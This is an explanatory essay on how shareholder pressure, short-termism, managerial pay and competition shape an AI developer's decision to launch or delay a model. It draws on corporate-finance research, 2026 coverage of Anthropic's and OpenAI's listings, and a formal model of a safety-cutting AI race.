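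In Hart and Zingales's model, each shareholder places a weight on harm to other people, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. The model assumes that shareholders apply this weight only when they feel responsible for a decision, as they do when they vote on it. They then prefer the less harmful option if

weight on harm > profit given up ÷ harm avoided.

If the developer pays for none of the harm, the weight must exceed 20/27, which is 0.74 again. The number is the same because harm affects the choice equally whether the company pays for it or its owners mind it. At L = 0.2, waiting costs the company $14.6 million and spares other people $21.6 million of harm, so the weight must exceed about 0.68. Someone who would give up 50 cents to spare a stranger a dollar of harm is unusually generous, but would still vote to launch.

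Even if most shareholders would vote to wait, a takeover could override their preference. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

1. Investors expect the developer to wait, so at L = 0.2 the whole company is worth $79.4 million. It would be worth $94 million if it launched.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers $85 million and plans to launch. The bidder also announces that anyone who refuses to sell will later have to accept a lower price.
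3. Each small shareholder knows that one person's decision will hardly affect the result, so none feels responsible for it. Selling pays more than refusing, and they sell.
4. The bidder launches the model and makes $9 million.

The process doesn't work in reverse, because a benefactor who wanted to make a reckless company wait would have to pay $94 million for a company that would then be worth $79.4 million. American law now makes it much harder to threaten shareholders with a lower price, and poison pills in effect force bidders to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. Martin Shkreli, for example, cited such a duty after his company, Turing, raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold.

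People may also avoid decisions that would make them feel responsible. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door after being warned that a fund-raiser might visit. Someone who owns shares through a pension fund rarely faces such decisions, because the fund's managers cast the votes. When shareholders do vote, they vote in proportion to their wealth, while the people at risk from an accident may own no shares.

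### What directors and chief executives gain

Bebchuk and Tallarita, who teach law at Harvard, oppose stakeholder governance although they want companies to treat stakeholders better. They doubt that directors who were free to help stakeholders would do so, because directors' pay and careers depend on shareholders.

Their evidence comes partly from 20 large companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. In 2018 these companies paid each outside director about $318,000 on average, 56% of it in shares. Performance-related pay made up 91% of the chief executives' earnings. Only three companies tied the chief executive's bonus to any measured result for stakeholders, and the weights were mostly tiny. At Marriott, employee satisfaction counted for 1% of the chief executive's pay and guest satisfaction for 2%. The only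 substantial weight was the 19% that Duke Energy gave to employee safety.

Directors also depend on shareholders for their next job. After Pennsylvania passed anti-takeover rules in 1990, directors whose companies opted out of any of them were three times as likely to gain another board seat within three years as directors whose companies kept them all. In another study that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite, a contested board election cost the typical sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in future income. Employees and customers have no comparable power over a director's career. In the launch example, a chief executive who owned 1% of the developer would gain $146,000 by launching at L = 0.2 and nothing by preventing $21.6 million of harm to strangers.

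Bebchuk and Tallarita also think accepting stakeholder governance would do damage, because directors could cite stakeholders' interests to excuse poor results and politicians might see less need for laws that would actually protect people. In *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, William Savitt of the law firm Wachtell Lipton and the law scholar Aneil Kovvali replied that, in their experience, business leaders already have to focus too heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings. They admitted that a broader model would not solve every problem, but argued that companies need it to keep public support and that "doing nothing" should not be an option.

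This reply does not answer the point about incentives. If shareholder pressure makes executives neglect everyone else, permission to consider other groups will change little while that pressure remains. Bebchuk and Tallarita do want government to act, through stronger labour and consumer laws and taxes on carbon. Their claim that stakeholder governance would weaken demand for such laws is more speculative. Kovvali later called this the "stark choice hypothesis" and challenged it, according to *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (2023), a response by other critics of stakeholder governance. A government can raise L and also let directors consider outsiders, and a board that wants to wait may even welcome a law that forces its rivals to wait too.

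### When treating people well makes money, and when it does not

In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011), finance professor Alex Edmans tested whether satisfied employees are good for shareholders by measuring the returns from holding the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" from 1984 to 2009. These shares returned 3.5 percentage points a year more than a benchmark that adjusts for risk and share price patterns known to affect returns, and 2.1 points more than other companies in the same industries. Over 25 years, an extra 3.5% a year more than doubles an investor's money relative to the benchmark.

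These companies' profits also beat investors' expectations more often than other companies' did. That suggests the market had underrated them, and it counts against the idea that managers were just being generous with shareholders' money. The study cannot prove that satisfaction caused the higher returns, since a well-run company may produce both. But it is good evidence that looking after employees and making money for shareholders are often compatible, especially over many years, though managers may not be able to wait that long for the market to notice.

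Nursing homes provide evidence that the interests of owners and patients can conflict. Atul Gupta and co-authors studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. The study covered short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Healthier patients tended to choose homes owned by private equity, which made those homes look safer than they were. To correct for this, the researchers used how far patients lived from different homes, because people often choose one nearby. They found that private equity ownership raised the risk of death during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell.

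The estimate applies to patients whose choice depended on distance, and other owners may also reduce care to save money. But those who died were the homes' customers, whom competition should in theory protect. Frail patients and their families cannot easily judge care in advance, patients seldom move once they arrive, and Medicare pays much of the bill. A company that saves money by giving them worse care may therefore lose few customers. The same could be true of an insurer that uses AI to handle claims, if its customers cannot tell that the system wrongly rejects some claims.

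The studies are compatible because the people affected differ in how well they can protect themselves. Employees at the best-rated companies know how their employer treats them and can leave, and an unhappy, badly staffed workforce soon costs the company money. Nursing home patients have much less information and fewer alternatives, and strangers, like those in the launch example, have the least protection.

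### What stakeholders got when companies were sold

State constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders when they sell a company, provide a more direct test of stakeholder governance. Labour unions had supported the statutes because they feared that buyers would dismiss workers. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines the documents for 110 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each company was worth at least $50 million and was incorporated in a state with such a statute.

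Directors and executives had plenty of opportunity to ask for protection. The typical sale took nearly six months to negotiate, other possible buyers showed interest in 89% of cases, and the terms improved during the talks in 78%. Shareholders received an average of 30% more than the previous share price. Each company's executives together made an average of $60.6 million on their own shares, but a few enormous sales raised that average, and the median was $13.1 million. They received another $24.5 million on average in severance and similar payments. In 27% of sales, the buyer committed beforehand to keeping the chief executive.

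Sellers obtained almost no protection for employees. In a summary based on a slightly smaller sample of 105 sales, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) reported that sellers negotiated no limit on dismissals in 95% of them. In the few sales that had such limits, employees had no right to enforce them. Some buyers promised to keep the headquarters where it was or continue local donations, but those promises were vague. Sellers generally obtained no protection for customers, suppliers or the environment either. The published version, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2022), calls the few protections that existed "generally cosmetic".

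These results fit the argument about incentives well. A limit on dismissals might have made a buyer pay less, and the people negotiating the deal were about to sell their own shares. The researchers considered two other explanations, that sellers were unsure what the statutes allowed or that they feared shareholders would reject the deal, and found both unconvincing.

The study covers only sales that went through, so it leaves out any board that turned down a buyer to protect its staff. Directors who are about to leave also have less reason to worry about the company's reputation than those who expect to stay. The sales are therefore strong evidence that permission alone does not protect stakeholders when protection costs the decision-makers money, but weaker evidence about how boards make ordinary product decisions.

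### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019 more than 180 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable statement promising to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The association's 1997 statement had said that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders, and many commentators saw the new one as a turning point.

Bebchuk and Tallarita contacted 173 of the companies that signed the Roundtable's statement and asked who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive and one said the board. Boards normally approve important changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change much. They also read the governance guidelines of the 20 companies on the Roundtable's board. Ten revised their guidelines in the year after the statement,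 but nine of these left the company's purpose as it was. The tenth, S&P Global, added that addressing stakeholders' concerns advances the interests of shareholders.

Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, replied that most of the signers believed they were already running their companies this way and so did not need to ask their boards. He may be right. Most of the companies did not respond to the survey, and neither the survey nor the guidelines can show how well the companies treated anyone. But Bolten's explanation also implies that signing did not commit the companies to do anything differently. A similar statement from an AI developer would be more informative if it specified how much revenue the company would give up, and under what conditions.

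### Investors who own part of everything

Pension funds and index funds hold small stakes in most listed companies, so an accident caused by one AI developer can reduce the value of their other investments. Such investors should care about the total value of their holdings, an idea that Hart and Zingales mention in their survey of research on companies' goals.

Suppose that the developer pays for 20% of the harm, other listed companies bear 60%, and people with no shares bear the rest. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company then bears 1% of the 80% that falls on those companies, and 80% is above the 0.74 threshold. For the companies in its portfolio as a whole, launching is worth 100 − 24 = 76 and waiting is worth 80 − 2.4 = 77.6. The fund's managers would therefore want the developer to wait, even if they cared only about returns. They would have a stronger reason if the fund also held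 shares in a competitor that gained some of the sales. If the competitor gained $10 million of the $20 million in lost earnings, the threshold would fall to 10/27, or about 0.37.

By this argument, self-interested shareholders have a reason to want safer AI, and that reason gets stronger as the possible harm grows and spreads. But the fund would gain only 1% of $1.6 million from waiting, or $16,000, which would barely pay for someone to study the safeguards, and most of the benefit would go to other funds. The fund would also have to learn of the risk before the launch and persuade directors whose pay depends on one company's shares. It may also own chipmakers and AI adopters whose profits from a faster launch could outweigh the expected harm.

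The fund's calculation still leaves out harm to people who own no shares. Not all the effects of common ownership are good for the public, either. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who maximise the combined value of competing companies could use their joint market power against customers without making an agreement that competition authorities could punish.

Investors do not yet seem to be slowing AI deployment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors could price in AI's risks but more often reward speed. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with how shareholders have voted.

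### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of listed American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, although regulators let companies exclude some of them. In 1951, a court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a proposal to desegregate its buses. Since the late 1970s, regulators have been more willing to allow proposals on important public issues. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic increase in shareholder activity on environmental and social questions, with shareholders sometimes pressing for steps that could lower a company's market value.

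Shareholder proposals on AI at the large technology companies have mostly asked for information. In December 2023 about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals in 2024 won about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet, Google's parent company. A proposal that Amazon set up a board committee on AI won about 10% that year. In December 2024 about 36% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of how the company obtains training data. None of these proposals passed, and they would not have bound the directors if they had.

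The results at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside investors. Both companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, held mainly by their founders, who have enough votes to defeat any outside proposal. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he opposed the proposal, the 17% in favour came from the remaining 39%, so at least 43% of the other votes supported it. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 51%, and the same calculation gives at least 36%.

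Founder control does not explain the votes at Amazon or Microsoft, where no founder has a majority. Many shareholders there either trusted the board or did not think another report or committee was worthwhile. Support for a report is also weak evidence of whether shareholders would accept lower profits. A shareholder who thinks only about returns may support a report to learn about a lawsuit over training data, while someone who cares deeply about outsiders may oppose it because they think it would achieve nothing. None of these votes was a choice between $94 million now and $79.4 million with fewer accidents.

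Friedman would have objected to such a vote even if it had passed. He thought that shareholders who push a company towards social causes make the other shareholders pay for those causes. Hart and Zingales see voting as the best way to find out what the owners want, and point out that a founder can also keep control to protect a policy that costs money. Zuckerberg could delay a model for three months, or release it over outside shareholders' objections, without fear that they would vote him out.

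## How short-term financial pressure works against long-run value

Few chief executives are as secure as Zuckerberg. Most need investors' approval to keep their jobs or to raise money, and many receive much of their pay in shares they will sell within a few years. They may therefore care more about this year's results than about a lawsuit in five years. Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve near-term results. It can hurt customers, employees and outsiders, and also shareholders who keep their shares.

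### A manager who discounts later costs

In the launch example, L was the share of the harm that the developer paid for. Launching was worth 100 − 30L million dollars to the developer and waiting was worth 80 − 3L million, so it would wait if L was above 0.74. That assumed that the manager cared as much about a dollar of later damages as about a dollar of sales today.

Suppose instead that the manager counts only 60% of later liability, perhaps because they have a 40% chance of leaving and selling their shares before any claim reaches court. To this manager, launching is worth 100 − 18L and waiting is worth 80 − 1.8L. Waiting looks better only if L exceeds 20/16.2, or about 1.23.

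| Share of harm the company pays (L) | Gain from waiting, counting all later liability ($ million) | Gain from waiting, counting 60% of it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14.6 | −16.8 |
| 0.74 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | −3.8 |
| 1.23 | 13.2 | About 0 |
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 4.3 |

Making the company pay for all the harm it causes (L = 1) is no longer enough to make the manager wait, even though launching costs the company an expected $7 million. To make the manager wait, courts would have to charge the company about 23% more than the victims lost. Shareholders could also get the manager to count at least 74% of later liability, for example by paying the manager in shares that can't be sold for several years.

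Short-termism changes this decision only when L is between 0.74 and 1.23. At L = 0.2, even a perfectly patient manager would launch, because other people bear most of the harm. Longer time horizons would therefore do little to protect strangers unless the company also had to pay for more of the harm.

### Why managers do it even when investors expect it

Shareholders do not want managers to waste money, and they know that managers are tempted to. Michael Jensen, who wanted companies to maximise their long-run market value, thought that managers became short-sighted when they cared too little about the share price or misunderstood it. In his view, a manager who did care would gain nothing by inflating earnings, because investors would see through it. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, agreed that investors would not be fooled, but used a model to show that managers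 would inflate earnings anyway.

1. A company's earnings have a lasting part and a passing part, such as one unusually large order. Nobody can tell the two apart, so investors forecast from the company's record. For each extra dollar it earns this year, they raise their forecast for every later year by α₀ dollars.
2. The manager can add b dollars to this year's earnings at a cost of c(b) dollars next year, for example by spending less time on existing clients. Investors cannot see how much of this goes on. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return shareholders require, and each further dollar costs more. Shareholders would do best if b were zero.
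3. The manager sells a fraction π of his or her shares at this year's price and keeps the rest.
4. An extra dollar of earnings pays the shareholders a dollar now. It also raises the company's market value by α₀/r, because investors expect α₀ more every year from then on. The manager profits from that increase on the shares sold.
5. Next year's cost reduces the manager's income only from the shares he or she has kept.

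The manager keeps adding to earnings until the gain from one more dollar equals its cost:

1 + πα₀/r = (1 − π) × c′(b)/(1 + r)

Here c′(b) is what the company loses next year for the last dollar it adds this year. Rearranging gives Stein's main result:

**c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]**

If the manager sells no shares, π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r and the manager leaves earnings alone. Suppose r is 10%, α₀ is 0.5 and the manager sells a tenth of the shares. Each extra dollar of earnings raises the company's market value by $5, and the manager will give up as much as $1.83 next year to report it. If the manager sells a fifth, the figure rises to $2.75.

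Investors can work this out too. Suppose a company has underlying earnings of $100 million a year, and its manager always adds $10 million to the current year's earnings at a cost of $15 million in the next. The company reports $95 million every year (100 + 10 − 15). Investors know about the habit, so they add back $5 million and correctly estimate underlying earnings at $100 million. The habit costs the company $5 million a year without misleading investors.

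If the manager stops, the company reports only $85 million that year, because it still bears the cost of the previous year's boost. Investors cannot see that the manager has stopped, so they add back the usual $5 million and conclude that underlying earnings have fallen to $90 million. With the numbers above, they cut the company's value by $50 million. A manager who is about to sell shares will not want to take that loss for good behaviour that nobody can observe.

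Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides each act sensibly but both end up worse off than if they could trust each other. To avoid this, investors would need to see what the manager was doing, or the manager would need to care less about the current price. More intelligent investors would not solve the problem. Stein's π can also stand for the chance of a takeover at the current price, or for a company's need to sell new shares. A company with plenty of cash has a lower π, so it is freer to invest for the long run.

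An AI developer can improve this year's results in many ways that investors would struggle to notice. It could move engineers from monitoring to sales features, or run fewer tests before a launch. Investors can see the launch date and the revenue, but not how hard the testers looked for problems. The model therefore suggests that pressure would affect the thoroughness of safety work more than it would affect a delay that the company announces and explains.

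### What executives do to meet their targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 401 companies. They found that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings. The executives cared most about hitting two targets, the company's earnings in the same quarter a year before and analysts' average forecast. To hit them, they preferred real changes to the business over accounting adjustments, possibly because the Enron scandal had discredited creative accounting.

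Most of these executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, since investors can react sharply to a small earnings miss. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast for late 2004 by one cent, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*. Executives reasoned that investors expect a well-run company to find an extra cent somewhere, so a miss suggests hidden trouble. This reasoning is very close to Stein's model.

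Only about 10% of the people Graham and his co-authors approached responded, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they did. They also said they would make small or moderate sacrifices, so the 78% figure measures how common the attitude is rather than how much value companies lose.

Company accounts provide more direct evidence. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) compares companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those that just missed, using data on about 1,500 listed American companies from 1990 to 2018. If only luck separated the two groups, they should otherwise be similar. But spending on research and development grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast, and their patenting grew 23% less over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Managers might prefer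 to cut research because, under accounting rules, a company subtracts research spending from profit immediately but spreads the cost of a factory over many years.

Managers had personal reasons to meet the forecast. Chief executives and chief financial officers who just met it earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, compared with an average chance of leaving of 12.3%.

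Terry warns that these comparisons do not measure the effect of meeting a target. The comparisons suggest that some companies met their targets by cutting research, but companies able to make such cuts may differ in other ways. To estimate how short-term pressure affects the whole economy, he built a model and fitted it to the data. In the model, this pressure lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points and people's welfare by about 1%.

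In Terry's model, short-term pressure also raises the average company's value by about 1%, because managers want larger research budgets than are good for shareholders, and profit targets restrain them. The pressure hurts outsiders who would have learned from the research. Terry and Stein thus disagree about whether short-term pressure hurts shareholders. Terry's estimate of the harm to society depends on research benefiting outsiders, which is doubtful for some AI research. If pressure made a developer cut work on dangerous capabilities, outsiders might gain.

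### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Employees may also be injured more often when a company tries to meet an earnings forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined analysts' forecasts with injury records that American workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator between 2002 and 2011. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share. The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at these companies and 3.69 at the others.

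The injuries are consistent with employees working faster and companies spending less on training and supervision. At the companies that just met forecasts, injuries rose with output per employee and when discretionary spending fell. Company accounts do not list safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel inferred it from broader categories. Companies close to their targets may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, so the study does not prove that the targets caused the injuries.

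Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against workplace injuries cost more. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In the launch example's terms, a higher L seems to protect people even when managers are under pressure. The UCLA review also mentions later research with similar results for people outside the company. In one study, companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when they were close to their forecasts than in quarters when the result was not in doubt.

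Analysts may nevertheless make workplaces safer overall. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially if their internal governance is weak or their industry has few union members. Managers at these companies also talk about safety more often when they discuss results with investors. Analysts' scrutiny could keep a company's injury rate below its competitors' in most years, and pressure to meet their forecasts could still raise it when the company is one cent short.

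### The case that short-termism is overstated

Some economists doubt that short-termism does much harm. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, has pointed out that critics have accused American companies of it since around 1980, and that profits should have suffered by now if the critics were right. Profits have stayed high. This is a good argument against the idea that short-termism is ruining American business. But a loss of growth as small as Terry's estimate would be hard to see in national profits, which also leave out most of what an injured worker loses.

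Even investors who hold shares only briefly have reason to welcome long-term projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader who will sell next month still gains when a company makes a good investment today, because the share price rises long before the investment pays off. Share prices do tend to rise when companies outside the oil industry announce that they will invest more. Jensen took this as evidence that the stock market does not discourage investment. Stein replied that it is much weaker evidence than that, because if managers under pressure reject all but the most profitable projects, any project they do announce will be especially good news.

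Experience abroad also provides only weak evidence that shareholder pressure harms investment. Stein cited a survey of about 500 companies in the 1980s in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. The researchers saw this as a competitive advantage for Japan. But the Japanese economy stagnated for much of the following decades, so freedom from shareholder pressure does not guarantee that a company will invest well.

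Start-ups are stronger evidence for the sceptics, since investors often pay high prices for companies that lose money for years. Stein's model can account for this. When a company's main product does not yet exist, investors can learn little about its future from its current earnings, so α₀ is low. If α₀ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the most that the manager in the example above would give up next year for an extra dollar today would fall from $1.83 to $1.34.

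### Pressure on developers before they list

AI developers grew large while investors cared more about their prospects than their current profit. They still face short-term pressure, because investors judge those prospects by signs such as revenue growth, user numbers and how a new model compares with its rivals. A developer can improve all of these by launching early.

A privately held AI developer also has to worry about its price. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private funding round in May 2026 that valued it at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The new investors received about 7% of the company. At the February valuation, the same money would have bought about 17%. A developer that expects to raise money again soon therefore has a strong reason to avoid a weak few months, just as a listed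 company does.

Large commitments to buy computing power can push a developer to launch rather than wait if waiting would leave it short of cash. The commitment alone should not affect the choice. If a developer must pay $60 million whether or not it launches, the payment lowers the value of launching and the value of waiting by the same amount. But a developer that ran short of cash while waiting would have to borrow or sell shares at a bad time, and it might launch to avoid that. A company with large commitments therefore needs more cash in reserve to be able to wait.

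OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing in June 2026, but in September Altman said that it would not go public that year. He told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", this was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He added that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment and on how the industry and governments could cooperate. He spoke amid calls to slow AI development, after a researcher had left Anthropic over safety concerns.

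Altman's explanation fits Stein's model, since a company that expects costly safety work might sensibly avoid being judged on quarterly results. But it also fits a simpler worry that frightened investors might pay less for the shares. Altman did not say that a listing would have made OpenAI less careful, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

OpenAI still faces pressure to advertise its growth, even though it is private. Three days before Altman's interview, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that revenue from business customers had grown 32% between June and July. She was giving a monthly figure, whereas most listed companies report only quarterly.

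### Anthropic's results and its first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic, a leading developer, went ahead with its listing, and its filings contain detailed financial figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

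Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.

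Without the charges for donations, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It reported the charges weeks before its listing, when a company might want to show higher profits. This is only weak evidence of patience. In Stein's model, managers cut spending that investors cannot distinguish from poor performance, but the filing identified these charges, so investors could easily ignore them.

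A developer might therefore protect its safety budget by publishing it, so that investors would not mistake careful testing for high costs. This would probably help only a little, because companies already report research spending separately and Terry's results suggest that some cut it anyway. In a small example from Stein, the chip maker Analog Devices funded start-ups whose losses did not appear in its own results. After a 1985 change in accounting standards forced it to include them, its annual investment in start-ups fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, even though it reported the losses on a separate line and kept increasing its own research.

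Anthropic's main long-term burden is the roughly $895.4 billion it has committed to spend over about two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. Revenue does not have to grow at 47% a quarter to cover these sums, but the commitments would make a halt in growth costly.

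For the moment, however, Anthropic could afford many delays like the six-week one in November before it ran short of cash. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its listing raised a record $81.3 billion more, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the model delayed in November would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, the delay cost about $0.8 billion in sales, or roughly half of one percent of what the company had available in September.

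Anthropic's listing has created new sources of pressure. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and the investment bank Needham had already told its clients to buy, with a target price of $150, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Analysts like Needham's will now produce forecasts for Anthropic to meet or miss. Outside shareholders have little power to replace the board after a miss, because Anthropic's founders and a trust control who sits on it. But a lower share price would still reduce the wealth of employees waiting to sell.

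Observers disagree about how going public would affect Anthropic. When the company announced its plans to do so in June, SAN expected "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if OpenAI released a stronger model and investors decided that Anthropic had been too safe. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that, in the near term, Anthropic would put making its coding tool cheaper to run ahead of making it more capable. If Forrester is right, pressure from the stock market could slow some of Anthropic's work on capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might pay less for the shares because a public benefit corporation has to weigh other interests.

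There is little evidence so far to test these predictions. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This shows strong demand at the offer price, but the bankers who set that price may already have allowed for the company's legal form. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in the same month as the listing, so listing did not immediately stop it from waiting. As of early December 2026, it had not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company.

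Anthropic had at least warned investors that caution might cost them money. In its first public filing, the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the November update, it added that AI might soon speed up the company's progress enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy. Shareholders who have read such warnings are less likely to take a delay as a sign of hidden weakness.

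The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded from the filing that Anthropic would slow the development of more capable models only if the rest of the industry did too. He also calculated that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations had brought in cash in the first half of the year. With that much money, Anthropic is probably reluctant to slow down alone more because of its competitors than because of its next quarterly results.

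## Competition among AI developers and the cost of waiting

Anthropic has the money to wait, but a delay gives its competitors time to catch up. Customers may switch to a rival's newer model, and some will not come back. A developer deciding whether to delay therefore has to guess what other developers will do. Developers that would all prefer to wait may launch anyway, because none trusts the others to hold back.

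### How a rival changes the launch decision

In the launch example, L is the share of the harm that the developer pays for. Launching now is worth 100 − 30L million dollars and waiting three months is worth 80 − 3L million, so the developer waits if L is above 0.74. Suppose a rival launches during those three months and takes some of the developer's customers, so that waiting earns $60 million instead of $80 million. Waiting is then worth 60 − 3L million, and the developer waits only if L is above 40/27, or about 1.48, so even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused (L = 1) would launch now.

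If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other and each earns $80 million again. But either could earn more by launching alone and taking the other's customers. Suppose that doing so earns $120 million. The table shows what the developer expects to make, in millions of dollars, if each company pays for all the harm its own model does (L = 1).

| | Rival launches | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
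| Developer launches | 70 | 90 |
| Developer waits | 57 | 77 |

Launching pays better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch and make $70 million each, although they would have made $77 million each by waiting. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever L is between 0.74 and 1.48. The companies could avoid it with a joint delay that both could enforce.

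At L = 0.2, neither company would want a joint delay, because each makes $94 million if both launch and $79.4 million if both wait. An agreement between developers can remove the fear of losing customers, but it does not address harm that neither pays for. They would need another reason to sign, such as concern for outsiders, fear of regulation, or the chance to spend less on the race.

A developer that waits alone still reduces the expected harm from its own model by $27 million. The benefit is smaller if the customers it loses make its less careful rival's model more dangerous.

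### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far n teams would cut safety if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
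4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e. The number e stands for enmity: at e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, a careless team can easily beat a more capable one.

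Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ. Its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

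se/µ = 1/n, which gives **s = µ/(en)**

If µ/(en) is more than 1, teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). More teams (a larger n) make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

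| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to have any chance of winning. Without that knowledge, it would choose precautions that suit an average team. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

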